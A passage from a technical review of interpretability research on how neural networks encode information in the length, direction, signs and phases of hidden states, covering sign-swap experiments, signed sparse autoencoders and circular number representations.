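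The reversal might instead come from using the same absolute displacement in every model. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the lengths of hidden states vary across layers and architectures. If a state has length 1.5, rescaling it with a displacement of 2 multiplies it by 1 − 2/1.5 = −0.33. This reverses the state's direction, although rescaling was meant to change only its length. A rotation that moves the state the same distance turns it by only about 84 degrees. If enough of TinyLlama's states were this short, rescaling could do more damage because it changed their direction more.

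Training settings also affect the scale of hidden states. McClendon and colleagues continued training a model from the point where its typical coordinates were near their largest. The coordinates kept growing without weight decay, a common setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero, but shrank by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate.

A fixed displacement also affects tokens in the same prompt differently. The first token's state is often unusually long because a few of its coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. A displacement of 5 rotates a state of length 1,000 by only 0.3 degrees, compared with 14.4 degrees for a state of length 20. Setting the displacement as a fraction of each state's length would make the comparison fairer across tokens and models.

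### Evidence from newer models

Two more recent studies make it less likely that RMSNorm models generally depend on length. Guda tested 18 RMSNorm models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and found that their behaviour depended on direction and not on length.

Guda attributes this to norm concentration. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors with independent, normally distributed coordinates have nearly the same length. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation of the length is only about 1.1% of the mean. A network whose states behaved like this could store little information in their lengths. The lengths of real states vary more, by 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured.

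Norm concentration explains why length contains little information, but not why a model would tolerate an artificial change in length. A quantity that normally stays constant can still be essential, as body temperature is. In those Llama and Qwen models, a 25% change in length would be about three or four standard deviations, so a rescaled state may be much more unusual for the network than a rotated state that has moved the same distance.

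The other study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested rotation and length in two RMSNorm models. On prompts that ask for an answer without written reasoning, the researchers rotated the last token's hidden state towards a direction built from the model's own reasoning on the same question, without changing the state's length. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. When they varied the length of the inserted state from half to four times its original value, accuracy stayed between 83% and 87%.

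The researchers used the correct answers to decide which reasoning states to include, so these scores don't measure how well the models could do unaided, but they are still useful for comparing length and direction. Rotating the state towards the average of reasoning states that had failed to produce the right answer reduced accuracy to 9% in LLaMA and 16% in Qwen. The effect of a rotation therefore depends heavily on where it points, which can't be learned from random rotations.

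The experiment changed only one token, in a late layer (29 of 32 in LLaMA and 25 of 28 in Qwen), so few layers remained in which a change of length could become a change of direction. Vardhan and Teja disturbed the middle of the network, where many more layers follow, and the TinyLlama result could still reflect a real sensitivity to length at that depth.

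## Keeping only the signs of the coordinates

Dividing a hidden state by its length removes one number, the length, and keeps the ratios between the coordinates. Replacing every coordinate with its sign, +1 or −1, removes those ratios too, so a state of 4,096 numbers becomes 4,096 bits. Two studies from 2026 tested how much a network can still do with only the signs, one mainly in language models and the other in image classifiers.

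### Next-token prediction from signs

A language model ranks possible next tokens by the dot product of its final hidden state with each token's vector. *The Signs Were Always There* replaces every coordinate of the final state with its sign before this step, using 200 prompts for each of four models. The unaltered state scores 100% on the paper's accuracy measure, so accuracy seems to mean agreement with the model's own first choice, whether or not that choice was correct.

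| Model | First choice unchanged | First choice still in top five | In top five, using only the 800 largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 93.5% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% | 55.5% | 75.5% |

Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced top-five accuracy to 0% in every model. This is a weak control, because a random vector would also score close to 0% with a vocabulary of 32,000 or more tokens. The table has no row for absolute values alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would preserve.

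The last column uses only the signs of the 800 coordinates with the largest absolute values. In three of the four models, this worked clearly better than using all the signs, so the absolute values help identify which signs to trust. Even the best readout using only the signs of all coordinates changed the model's first choice on 35% of prompts.

### Sign agreement with a concept

The same study uses signs to detect concepts such as "animal" or "country". The researchers ran every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 concepts, they chose up to 50 example tokens. If p is the share of examples for which a coordinate is positive, and q is the share among all other tokens, the coordinate's score is

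score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

A score of 0.5 means the coordinate is positive equally often in both groups, and a score of 1 means its sign separates them perfectly. If a coordinate is positive for 90% of animals and 30% of other tokens, its score is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and its expected sign for animals is positive. The method keeps coordinates that score at least 0.75. A new token's agreement with the concept is the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign, so a token that matches on 34 of 40 has an agreement of 0.85.

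This count separated a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary with an average AUC of at least 0.998 in all four models. Testing on the same examples that defined the concept could inflate the result, but in Gemma the average was still 0.990 on examples not used in the definition. Signs also detected toxic text nearly as well as full hidden states. With the same labelled examples, a count over sign bits reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 across eight models, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for a linear probe.

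In running text, the AUC for concepts fell to between 0.82 and 0.96. Only about 58% of coordinates kept the sign they had for the isolated token, and those that changed sign tended to have small absolute values. The researchers do not settle whether the changing coordinates encode a word's syntactic role, the kind of information a relational test would need.

A coordinate's sign also depends on where zero is set. For some of their tests, the researchers subtracted each coordinate's average before taking its sign. In Gemma, averages over isolated tokens and averages over running text gave opposite signs for 48.5% of the coordinates.

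### Restoring and flipping signs

To test whether models use the signs, the researchers corrupted the subject token in factual prompts, which lowered the probability of the right answer. At one early layer, they then replaced the corrupted state's signs with those from the uncorrupted run and left its absolute values unchanged. Within the first 15% of the layers, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability in eight models. Using random signs instead lowered the probability below its corrupted level.

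Recovery fell to between 54% and 97% halfway through the networks, and to between 0% and 47% three quarters of the way through. By then, information about the answer has moved from the subject to other tokens. The study doesn't report the reverse repair, which would restore the absolute values and leave the signs corrupted.

In a second test, the researchers gave a concept's coordinates near the output the opposite of their expected signs, without changing the absolute values. The average logit of the concept's tokens fell by 19 to 24 in Gemma, depending on the concept, and by 5 to 14 in the other models. The exceptions were animals in Mistral and countries in Qwen3-32B, where it hardly changed.

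In the first of three controls, forcing the same coordinates to their expected signs changed Gemma's logits by only about 1 to 2. In the other two, flipping an equal number of random coordinates lowered the logits by 2 to 4, and flipping a different concept's coordinates, excluding any the two concepts shared, lowered them by about 1 to 3. The effect is therefore fairly specific to the concept.

The first control provides limited evidence because, as the paper explains, the large coordinates already have their expected signs, so forcing them to those signs barely edits the state. The random control has a different weakness. Flipping a coordinate moves it by twice its absolute value, and a concept's coordinates tend to be large, so flipping them probably moves the state farther than flipping random ones. The comparison with another concept is fairer, because that concept's coordinates should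 also be large.

### The 1981 experiment with images

The test in image classifiers adapts a classic experiment from signal processing. A Fourier transform breaks a photograph into waves, each a pattern of stripes whose contrast is the amplitude and whose position is the phase. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, combined the phases of each of two images with the amplitudes of the other and converted the results back into pictures. Each picture looked more like the image that supplied its phases.

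A picture with the original phases and every amplitude set to 1 was also recognizable, but one with the original amplitudes and every phase set to zero was not. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had already described such a zero-phase picture as a small bright region on a dark background. Waves with zero phase all peak at the same point and add up there, which produces the bright region. A recording of the sentence "Line up at the screen door" stayed intelligible when only the phases were kept, but not when only the amplitudes were kept.

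Oppenheim and Lim suggest that phase matters so much because it reflects where features such as lines and points are. Moving an image changes only its phases.

Amplitudes can contain information about a picture even when the picture made from them alone is unrecognizable. *Signal Reconstruction from Phase* (Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim, 1980) gives conditions under which the phases alone determine a signal, and similar conditions under which the amplitudes alone do. Someone who knows that a signal meets the second set of conditions can in principle recover it from its amplitudes, but making a picture by setting the phases to zero doesn't use that knowledge.

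### Moving signs from one image to another

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, carried out the swap inside image classifiers. For images A and B of different classes, Yıldırım took their hidden states at the same layer and built a hybrid:

hybrid = |h_A| · sign(h_B)

Each coordinate is multiplied separately. If h_A = (5, −4, 3) and h_B = (1, 2, −8), the hybrid is (5, 4, −3), which takes its absolute values from A (the magnitude donor) and its signs from B (the sign donor). Yıldırım then let the network finish its computation and recorded whether it predicted the class of A, the class of B or something else. In a network with complex numbers, the angle of each number replaces the sign.

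The test used 2,488 pairs of images from 100 classes, so a random guess would match a given donor 1% of the time. The table shows how often the prediction matched the sign or phase donor at the last block (a group of layers).

| Network | Design | Part taken from B | Accuracy on normal images | Prediction follows B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Sign | about 93% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Sign before ReLU | about 93% | 88% |
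| PRISM2D | Complex-valued, adapted from an architecture called PRISM | Phase | about 78% | 76% |
| GFNet | Real-valued with Fourier filters | Sign | about 78% | 75% |

The networks assigned the hybrid to B's class almost as often as they classify normal images correctly. ViT did so from its first block, PRISM2D and GFNet by early to middle depth, and ResNet only in its last few blocks. After the same swap on raw pixels, the classifiers chose the phase donor's class only about 14% of the time, although people readily recognize that donor in such pictures. Yıldırım concludes that the networks build the phase code themselves. But the pixel hybrids also look unlike anything in the training data, which could explain part of the difference.

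If absolute values were nearly the same for every image, the hybrid would be nearly identical to B's own state. Yıldırım found that the absolute values of two images had a correlation of about 0.6, well short of 1. When a third image replaced B as the sign donor, the prediction moved to the third image's class in 84% of cases late in PRISM2D and 75% in GFNet. GFNet still predicted B's class 12% of the time, which is odd because the new hybrid contains nothing from B.

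Another control replaced each image's absolute values with the average over a batch of images. Accuracy stayed near 78% in PRISM2D and GFNet and above 90% in ViT, so these networks don't need each image's own absolute values. Randomizing the phases instead reduced accuracy to about 2%. However, the paper's introduction reports that setting every magnitude to 1 also reduced accuracy to chance. That edit keeps all the phases, so the networks may still need the typical pattern of magnitudes.

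### Why ResNet's signs seem to be missing

Swapping the signs of the states between ResNet's blocks had almost no effect, because each block ends with a ReLU, which leaves no negative numbers, so the signs can't differ. When Yıldırım swapped signs just before the ReLU in the late blocks, predictions followed the sign donor up to 88% of the time.

The ReLU converts the sign into a difference between zero and a positive number. In the example above, it turns the hybrid (5, 4, −3) into (5, 4, 0) and B's state (1, 2, −8) into (1, 2, 0). The two now have the same active coordinates, and their absolute values preserve the pattern of zeros. Averaging over many images fills in most of the zeros, which explains why average absolute values reduced ResNet's accuracy to near chance, although they hardly affected the other networks.

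ResNet makes its final prediction from the spatial average of each channel, where a channel is one coordinate measured at every location in the image. Swapping only these averages between two images just before the final step changed the prediction to the other image's class 93% of the time. The averages come after a ReLU, so none is negative. Reading only their absolute values would lose nothing about the image's class, although doing the same just before the ReLU would lose a great deal.

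### What geometry alone predicts

Much of what both studies found follows from the geometry of high-dimensional vectors. Suppose that a state h has D coordinates, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The dot product of sign(h) with h is the sum of the absolute values, which average σ√(2/π). The length of sign(h) is √D and the length of h is about σ√D, so

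cos(sign(h), h) ≈ Dσ√(2/π) / (√D · σ√D) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

The signs alone thus give a vector only 37 degrees from the original, and the calculation does not depend on training. When the sign vector is rescaled to the length of h, it equals 0.80h plus an error that is perpendicular to h and 0.60 times as long. In 4,096 dimensions, this error typically changes the cosine with any given direction by only about 0.60/√4096, or 0.01. If the cosine between a state and a token's vector is 0.20, keeping only the signs changes it to about 0.16, give or take 0.01. A token with a clear lead will usually stay first, but tokens that are nearly tied can change places. The first table fits this pattern, as the model's first choice often lost first place but usually stayed near the top.

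The cosine between a real state and its signs can be lower than it is for a Gaussian state. This cosine equals the average absolute value of the coordinates divided by their root mean square, so a few huge coordinates lower it. For a state with 99 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, it is only 0.20.

For the hybrid, let a and b be two independent states of this kind. The dot product of |a|·sign(b) with b is the sum of |a_i||b_i|, and each term averages σ² × 2/π. Dividing by the two lengths gives

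cos(hybrid, b) ≈ 2/π ≈ 0.64

The dot product of the hybrid with a is a sum of terms a_i², each positive where the signs of a and b agree and negative where they differ. They agree on about half of the coordinates, so the terms cancel on average:

cos(hybrid, a) ≈ 0

The hybrid is about 50 degrees from the sign donor and at right angles to the magnitude donor, so a classifier that depends on direction should match the hybrid to the sign donor even if signs have no special role in the network. The same reasoning applies to repairing corrupted facts, since a state with the clean signs and corrupted absolute values is already much closer to the clean state.

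For complex numbers, the corresponding cosine between the hybrid and the phase donor is π/4, or about 0.79. A phase-only version of a single complex state also keeps π/4 of its squared length. Oppenheim and Lim cite Kermisch's analysis of phase-only holograms, in which the original object supplied about 78% of the light in the reconstructed image. The agreement with π/4 suggests that geometry also explains part of the effect of phase in the classic experiments.

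Yıldırım measured a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8 between the hybrid and its phase or sign donor, and proved that this cosine always equals the one between |h_A| and |h_B|. In the real-valued networks, it is higher than the 0.64 of the Gaussian case because the absolute values of the hidden states for different images are correlated, which puts the hybrid closer to the donor.

If the angle between two Gaussian states is θ degrees, their signs agree on about 1 − θ/180 of the coordinates, which is 50% at 90 degrees and 67% at 60 degrees. Counting matching signs is therefore a rough way to measure the angle between two states.

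### What the experiments add

The geometry describes one state and does not determine what later layers will do with it. Yıldırım's identity also holds for the Fourier transforms of raw pixels, where predictions rarely followed the phase donor, so being close to the donor is not enough to make the prediction follow it. Two results are therefore facts about the trained networks rather than the geometry. ViT still gives the right class when the swap happens in its first block, with many layers left to run, and three of the four classifiers hardly need an image's own absolute values.

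It is less clear whether the signs of these particular coordinates are special, because signs depend on the choice of axes. *The Signs Were Always There* acknowledges that the axes are arbitrary in theory but argues that trained networks use them in practice. Its next-token test gives little support for this. A random rotation makes the coordinates of almost any vector look Gaussian, so the signs on the new axes should still have a cosine of about 0.80 with the state. One could test the claim by rotating the states at random, taking or swapping their signs, and rotating them back. If the networks did equally well, the original axes would have no special role in these results.

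The concept scores are better evidence for special axes. Random axes would usually spread the difference between animals and other tokens thinly over all the coordinates. But the best single coordinate for a concept scored about 0.85 to 0.88 on average in the four models, compared with about 0.65 for random sets of tokens.

Both studies tested identity or category, such as the class of an image, the toxicity of a text or the next token. None of these tests required the network to distinguish two inputs with the same parts in different roles. The factual prompts do include a relation, such as "capital of", but it appears only in the words around the subject, and the researchers restored signs only for the subject. A relational image test could use pairs such as a cup on a book and a book on a cup, and check whether moving the signs from one image to the other also moves the arrangement.

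### Negative values and grammar

An earlier study comes closer to testing relations, because it tests grammar. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) edited neurons inside the MLPs, where the individual axes do have a meaning. A neuron's pre-activation is the number it computes before applying its activation function. Most current language models use smooth functions such as SiLU, which turn negative inputs into small negative outputs. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, whereas ReLU turns both into 0.

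The researchers selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they used to measure the deviation. They set the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. As one control, they did the same to 1% of neurons chosen at random. As another, they used the 20% to 50% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were closest to a bell curve, to produce a similar rise in perplexity.

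The main test, TSE, has about 350,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They cover subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The scoring is the same as in Vardhan and Teja's agreement test, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Unedited | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Control with similar perplexity | 1% random neurons |
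|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

In Llama and Mistral, the edit reduced grammatical accuracy almost to chance, but on BLiMP, a broader grammar test, accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 points in the three models. In Llama, the edit reduced general ability less than grammar. The average error on eight other tests rose by about 4 points, compared with 11 points for the control with similar perplexity. The contrast was weaker in Qwen.

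Subject-verb agreement depends on a relation between words, and it was among the phenomena most impaired when Kong and colleagues edited only the early layers. But the edit may have first impaired the model's ability to distinguish word categories. In Llama, it mainly made determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation harder to predict, and individual neurons in the smaller Pythia 1.4B separated types of word, such as prepositions from determiners. A model that confuses such words would also make agreement errors, even if it stored the link between subject and verb elsewhere.

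Setting a negative number to zero removes both its sign and its size. To test the sign separately, the researchers replaced each negative output with its absolute value. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, while setting the negative pre-activations of the same share of neurons to zero only about doubled it in Llama and Mistral. Reversing the sign moves each output twice as far as setting it to zero, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers didn't report how the reversal affected grammar.

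Reading only the signs would miss some of what these neurons do. For one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues listed the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separated most strongly. In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative and differed only in how far below zero they were. For neurons in Llama, the two pre-activations more often had opposite signs.

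## Sign in sparse autoencoders

The coordinates of a hidden state can be positive or negative, but most sparse autoencoders give their latents only non-negative strengths. They approximate a hidden state h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_P d_P

Here b is a fixed vector learned in training, each d is the direction of one latent, and each z is that latent's strength. The number of latents, P, is usually several times the number of coordinates in h, but only a small share of latents have nonzero strength for any one token.

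An encoder computes a linear score for every latent, much as a linear probe would, and then sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and JumpReLU does the same to every score below a positive threshold. TopK keeps only the k highest scores and sets any negative ones among them to zero.

Nonnegative activations suit concepts that are either present or absent. Researchers have found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and for Hebrew script, neither of which has an obvious opposite, and a strength of zero means that the concept is missing. Concepts with two poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, are harder to represent if the network stores the poles at opposite ends of one direction.

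### Two latents or one pole

Suppose that d is the direction for sentiment, and that a state contains 2d for a favourable review and −2d for an unfavourable one.

| Content of the state | Signed strength | Latent d alone | Latents d and −d | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| No sentiment | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| −2d | −2 | 0 | 0 and 2 | 2 |

A second latent pointing the opposite way distinguishes an unfavourable review from text with no sentiment. Subtracting its strength from the first latent's recovers the signed value, which for the unfavourable review is 0 − 2 = −2. A linear probe can do this subtraction with weights of 1 and −1, so splitting a concept over two latents loses no information in principle. Taking the absolute value loses the sign, because favourable and unfavourable reviews both get a strength of 2.

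Splitting also uses up a second latent, and nothing in the list of strengths shows that the two belong together. If they are latents 17 and 20,451, a researcher might interpret one without noticing the other, or delete favourable sentiment from a state and leave unfavourable sentiment in place. Comparing the latents' directions would reveal the link, since exact opposites have a cosine of −1. Splitting does not increase the number of active latents per token, because at most one of the pair needs to be active.

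A third option is to use the fixed vector b so that one non-negative latent covers both poles. If b contains −2d, a strength of 0 gives −2d and a strength of 4 gives 2d. However, every neutral text then needs a strength of 2, which is wasteful when most texts are neutral.

### Where the non-negative rule comes from

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace these encoders back to sparse coding, an older method for writing data as a sum of a few directions. For a fixed set of directions D, sparse coding looks for the strengths z that minimize

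½ |h − b − Dz|² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and R is a penalty for using many latents, with weight λ. One way to solve this is to alternate between changing z to reduce the error and adjusting the result for the penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first step gives each latent a score equal to the dot product of its direction with h − b. The second step finds the strengths that best balance closeness to these scores against the penalty.

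Zhu and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder performs one such round, using learned weights instead of the fixed directions. The penalty determines which rule the encoder applies.

| Penalty or limit | Negative strengths allowed? | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the strengths | No | ReLU, after subtracting λ from each score |
| Number of active latents | No | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
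| At most k active latents | No | TopK |
| At most k active latents | Yes | AbsTopK |

Keeping a positive score u adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds u²/2. The JumpReLU threshold is therefore √(2λ), above which keeping the score gives the lower loss.

The first three rows include a separate assumption that strengths cannot be negative. Without it, TopK becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. For the scores (3, −5, 1, −2) and k = 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −5, 0, 0). In one trained example, a single AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

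### AbsTopK on benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder had 16 latents per hidden-state coordinate. For AbsTopK and TopK, k was about a tenth of the number of coordinates, from 51 in Pythia to 256 in Qwen. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels.

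They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The table shows averages over the eight layers, and higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: predict a concept from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Spurious correlation removal: delete an unwanted cue that a probe relies on | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
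| Targeted probe perturbation: delete one concept without harming others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| RAVEL: separate different attributes of one entity | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unlearning: remove hazardous biology but keep general knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Absorption: avoid latents that miss cases because a narrower latent covers them | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied for best in one and lost seven. It won every comparison on the two concept-deletion tests, where its lead was also largest. The other differences are small, and the results come without margins of error.

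Another experiment used steering to make Qwen and Gemma less likely to comply with harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, and TopK raised it to 78.2. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. The difference-in-means method, which subtracts the average state for one set of labelled examples from the average for another, performed about as well as AbsTopK, with 80.6 on HarmBench and 75.8 on MMLU, but it needs labels for every concept.

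These comparisons give all the autoencoders the same number of latents. A signed latent can point in two opposite directions, so AbsTopK has twice as many directions to choose from as TopK. One would expect that alone to improve reconstruction, so a comparison with a TopK autoencoder twice as wide would be fairer.

### Conflicting results for the same rule

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tested AbsTopK because of another problem: two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different latents. This makes it harder to treat latents as the network's real concepts. Opposite pairs may contribute, because mathematical guarantees of a unique solution generally require that no two directions be nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

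The sign of a signed latent is ambiguous, since a strength of −2 along d describes the same vector as a strength of 2 along −d. One training run might assign positive values to "man" and another to "woman". Nelson and colleagues therefore treat two sets of latents as equivalent if they differ only in their order and signs.

On artificial data, AbsTopK lowered the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318 when the true directions were random, and from 0.357 to 0.303 when they formed clusters. The data combined 4,096 directions with positive and negative coefficients, and each autoencoder had 4,096 latents. The test's design favoured AbsTopK because a non-negative autoencoder would have needed twice as many latents.

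The results differed for real hidden states from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The last column of the table shows results for a signed autoencoder with two further changes. It penalizes overlap between the directions of latents that are likely to be active together, and its encoder refines the strengths in five steps instead of one. Each autoencoder again had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time.

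| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK | Signed, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, Pythia (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.148 |
| Reconstruction error, DINOv2 (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.191 |
| Similarity of directions between runs, Pythia | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.797 |
| Overlap of active latents between runs, Pythia | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.375 |
| Sparse probing, Pythia | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
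| Spurious correlation removal, Pythia | 0.381 | 0.330 | 0.293 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, Pythia | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

AbsTopK learned more consistent latents than TopK but reconstructed the states less accurately. The two performed equally well on sparse probing, but AbsTopK was worse at deleting concepts, the task on which Zhu and colleagues had found its clearest advantage. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the conflicting reconstruction results. The two studies also used different models and numbers of latents, so neither result is conclusive.

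The five-step version reconstructed best but was the worst of the three at removing spurious correlations, so more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee more useful latents. Nelson and colleagues note that this test deletes a concept by setting its latent to zero, which may favour TopK because a zero there clearly means the concept is absent. A signed latent could also do badly if its positive and negative values stood for unrelated concepts, since setting it to zero would delete both.

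### A signed latent with two thresholds

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, made the fairer comparison with a wider non-negative autoencoder. They started from the gated autoencoder, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. Their version gives each latent two thresholds:

- above δ₊, the strength is positive
- between −δ₋ and δ₊, the strength is zero
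- below −δ₋, the strength is negative

The second threshold is unnecessary. With δ₊ = 3 and δ₋ = 1, a latent is active when its score is above 3 or below −1. Subtracting 1 from every score changes these limits to 2 and −2, which a single threshold of 2 can express. The encoder already learns such a shift, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend the version with one threshold.

A test on synthetic data shows how a non-negative autoencoder can miss one side of a direction. The data had 128 directions with signed coefficients, 70% of them positive. A non-negative gated autoencoder with 128 latents recovered the positive side only roughly and almost entirely missed the negative side. With 256 latents it recovered both, and the signed version did equally well with 128.

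On real hidden states, the researchers compared a signed autoencoder with 16,384 latents to non-negative autoencoders with the same number and twice as many. The table shows the difference in R² (the share of the variation in the states that the reconstruction explains) with about 64 latents active per token. A positive difference means the signed autoencoder had the higher R².

| Source of the states | Against the same width | Against twice the width |
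|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0001 | +0.0005 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.013 | +0.022 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.002 | −0.001 |

The signed autoencoder roughly matched a non-negative one with twice as many latents, but the extra width hardly helped the non-negative version. Many of the wider autoencoder's latents were dead (never active). For the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 74% of its 32,768 latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use, compared with about 16,350 in the signed autoencoder. The signed autoencoder's advantage on this output may therefore come partly from keeping more latents in use, as well as from storing two poles in one latent.

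The possible reduction in latents also depends on how many features come in opposite pairs. If a share p of them do, a signed autoencoder needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents. With 1,000 features and p = 10%, that is 950 latents. Nobody knows the value of p. In the signed autoencoders, the share of latents with enough activity on both sides to measure ranged from 4% to 77%, but a latent can be active on both sides without representing a concept and its opposite.

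### What the two sides stand for

Wieciech and colleagues showed two language models text samples that activated each side of a signed latent, without saying which side was which, and asked whether the two sides were opposites. The models agreed on 135 latents and judged only 2 of them (1.5%) to have opposite sides. One of these separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

The judges classified 64% of the latents as combinations of unrelated concepts, about the same as for random pairings (65%) and AbsTopK latents (59%). They classified a similar share (63%) this way among pairs of non-negative latents chosen for their nearly opposite directions. Latents with nearly opposite directions are therefore usually not two halves of a split concept, which weakens the argument that non-negative autoencoders break up natural opposites.

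The audit has limits. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, and their agreement was moderate, though they correctly labeled all four clear pairs of opposites included as a check. The models were also small, so the proportion could differ in larger ones.

Geometry helps explain why a signed latent might combine unrelated concepts. Suppose two equally common features never occur together, and their directions have a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative. The best single direction for both loses this share of their squared length:

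loss = (1 + c) / 2

When two features share one signed latent, exact opposites lose nothing, features with a cosine of −0.5 lose a quarter, and features at right angles lose half. Training therefore rewards pairing features that point in opposite directions, whatever they mean, and may also pair features that aren't exact opposites if saving a latent outweighs the loss.

A signed latent can have opposite effects on the model's output at positive and negative values. The researchers set latents to strongly positive and strongly negative values and compared the resulting changes in next-token probabilities. They scored each pair of changes from 1 for exact opposites to −1 for changes that differ only in size. Signed latents averaged 0.83, while random directions of equal length scored between −0.35 and −0.49, probably because pushing in either direction mainly damaged the prediction.

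Nearly opposite pairs of non-negative latents scored only −0.38 to −0.71. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that one signed latent can control a concept in both directions and such a pair cannot. But if the directions in a pair were exactly d and −d, strengthening the second would be the same edit as weakening a signed latent along d, so the pair and the signed latent should score the same. The low scores therefore suggest that these pairs were not true opposites, rather than that splitting a real concept makes it harder to control.

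### No direct test of relations

None of the three studies tests whether signed latents preserve relational information better than non-negative ones. The benchmarks mostly concern categories, such as a text's topic or a word's first letter. RAVEL includes facts such as which country a city is in, but it tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing another, not whether the latents distinguish two entities that have swapped roles. Zhu and colleagues mention the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" as motivation, but their example latent distinguishes individual words.

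The algebra predicts when order would survive. Suppose two words have coefficients of −2 and −5 along some direction, and the sign of the difference shows which is the subject. With a signed latent, the difference is −2 − (−5) = 3, or −3 if the words are exchanged. A split pair gives strengths of 0 and 2 for the first word and 0 and 5 for the second, and a linear readout can recover the same difference from them. A single non-negative latent gives 0 for both words, so the order is lost. Absolute values of 2 and 5 preserve the order here, but they would fail for coefficients of −2 and 2. An experiment could compare all four readouts on sentences such as "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat".

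## Numbers and months on circles

A signed latent can store a quantity with two opposite poles, but some quantities have no poles because they return to where they started. January follows December, and the last digit of a number goes from 9 back to 0. A network can store such a quantity as an angle. It places the number n at the angle 2πn/T, where the period T is the number of steps in a full turn. The point then has the coordinates

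x = cos(2πn/T), y = sin(2πn/T)

When a number n is placed on a circle with period T, its angle, or phase, gives the remainder of n after division by T. With T = 10, each increase of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 3, 13 and 23 all lie at 108 degrees, and the phase gives the last digit.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 8 + 5, the angles are 288 and 180 degrees, which add up to 468. This is 108 degrees after a full turn, the position of 3, and the last digit of 13 is indeed 3. A network can't get this result by adding the two points as vectors, because their sum points halfway between them. It has to multiply coordinates:

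cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

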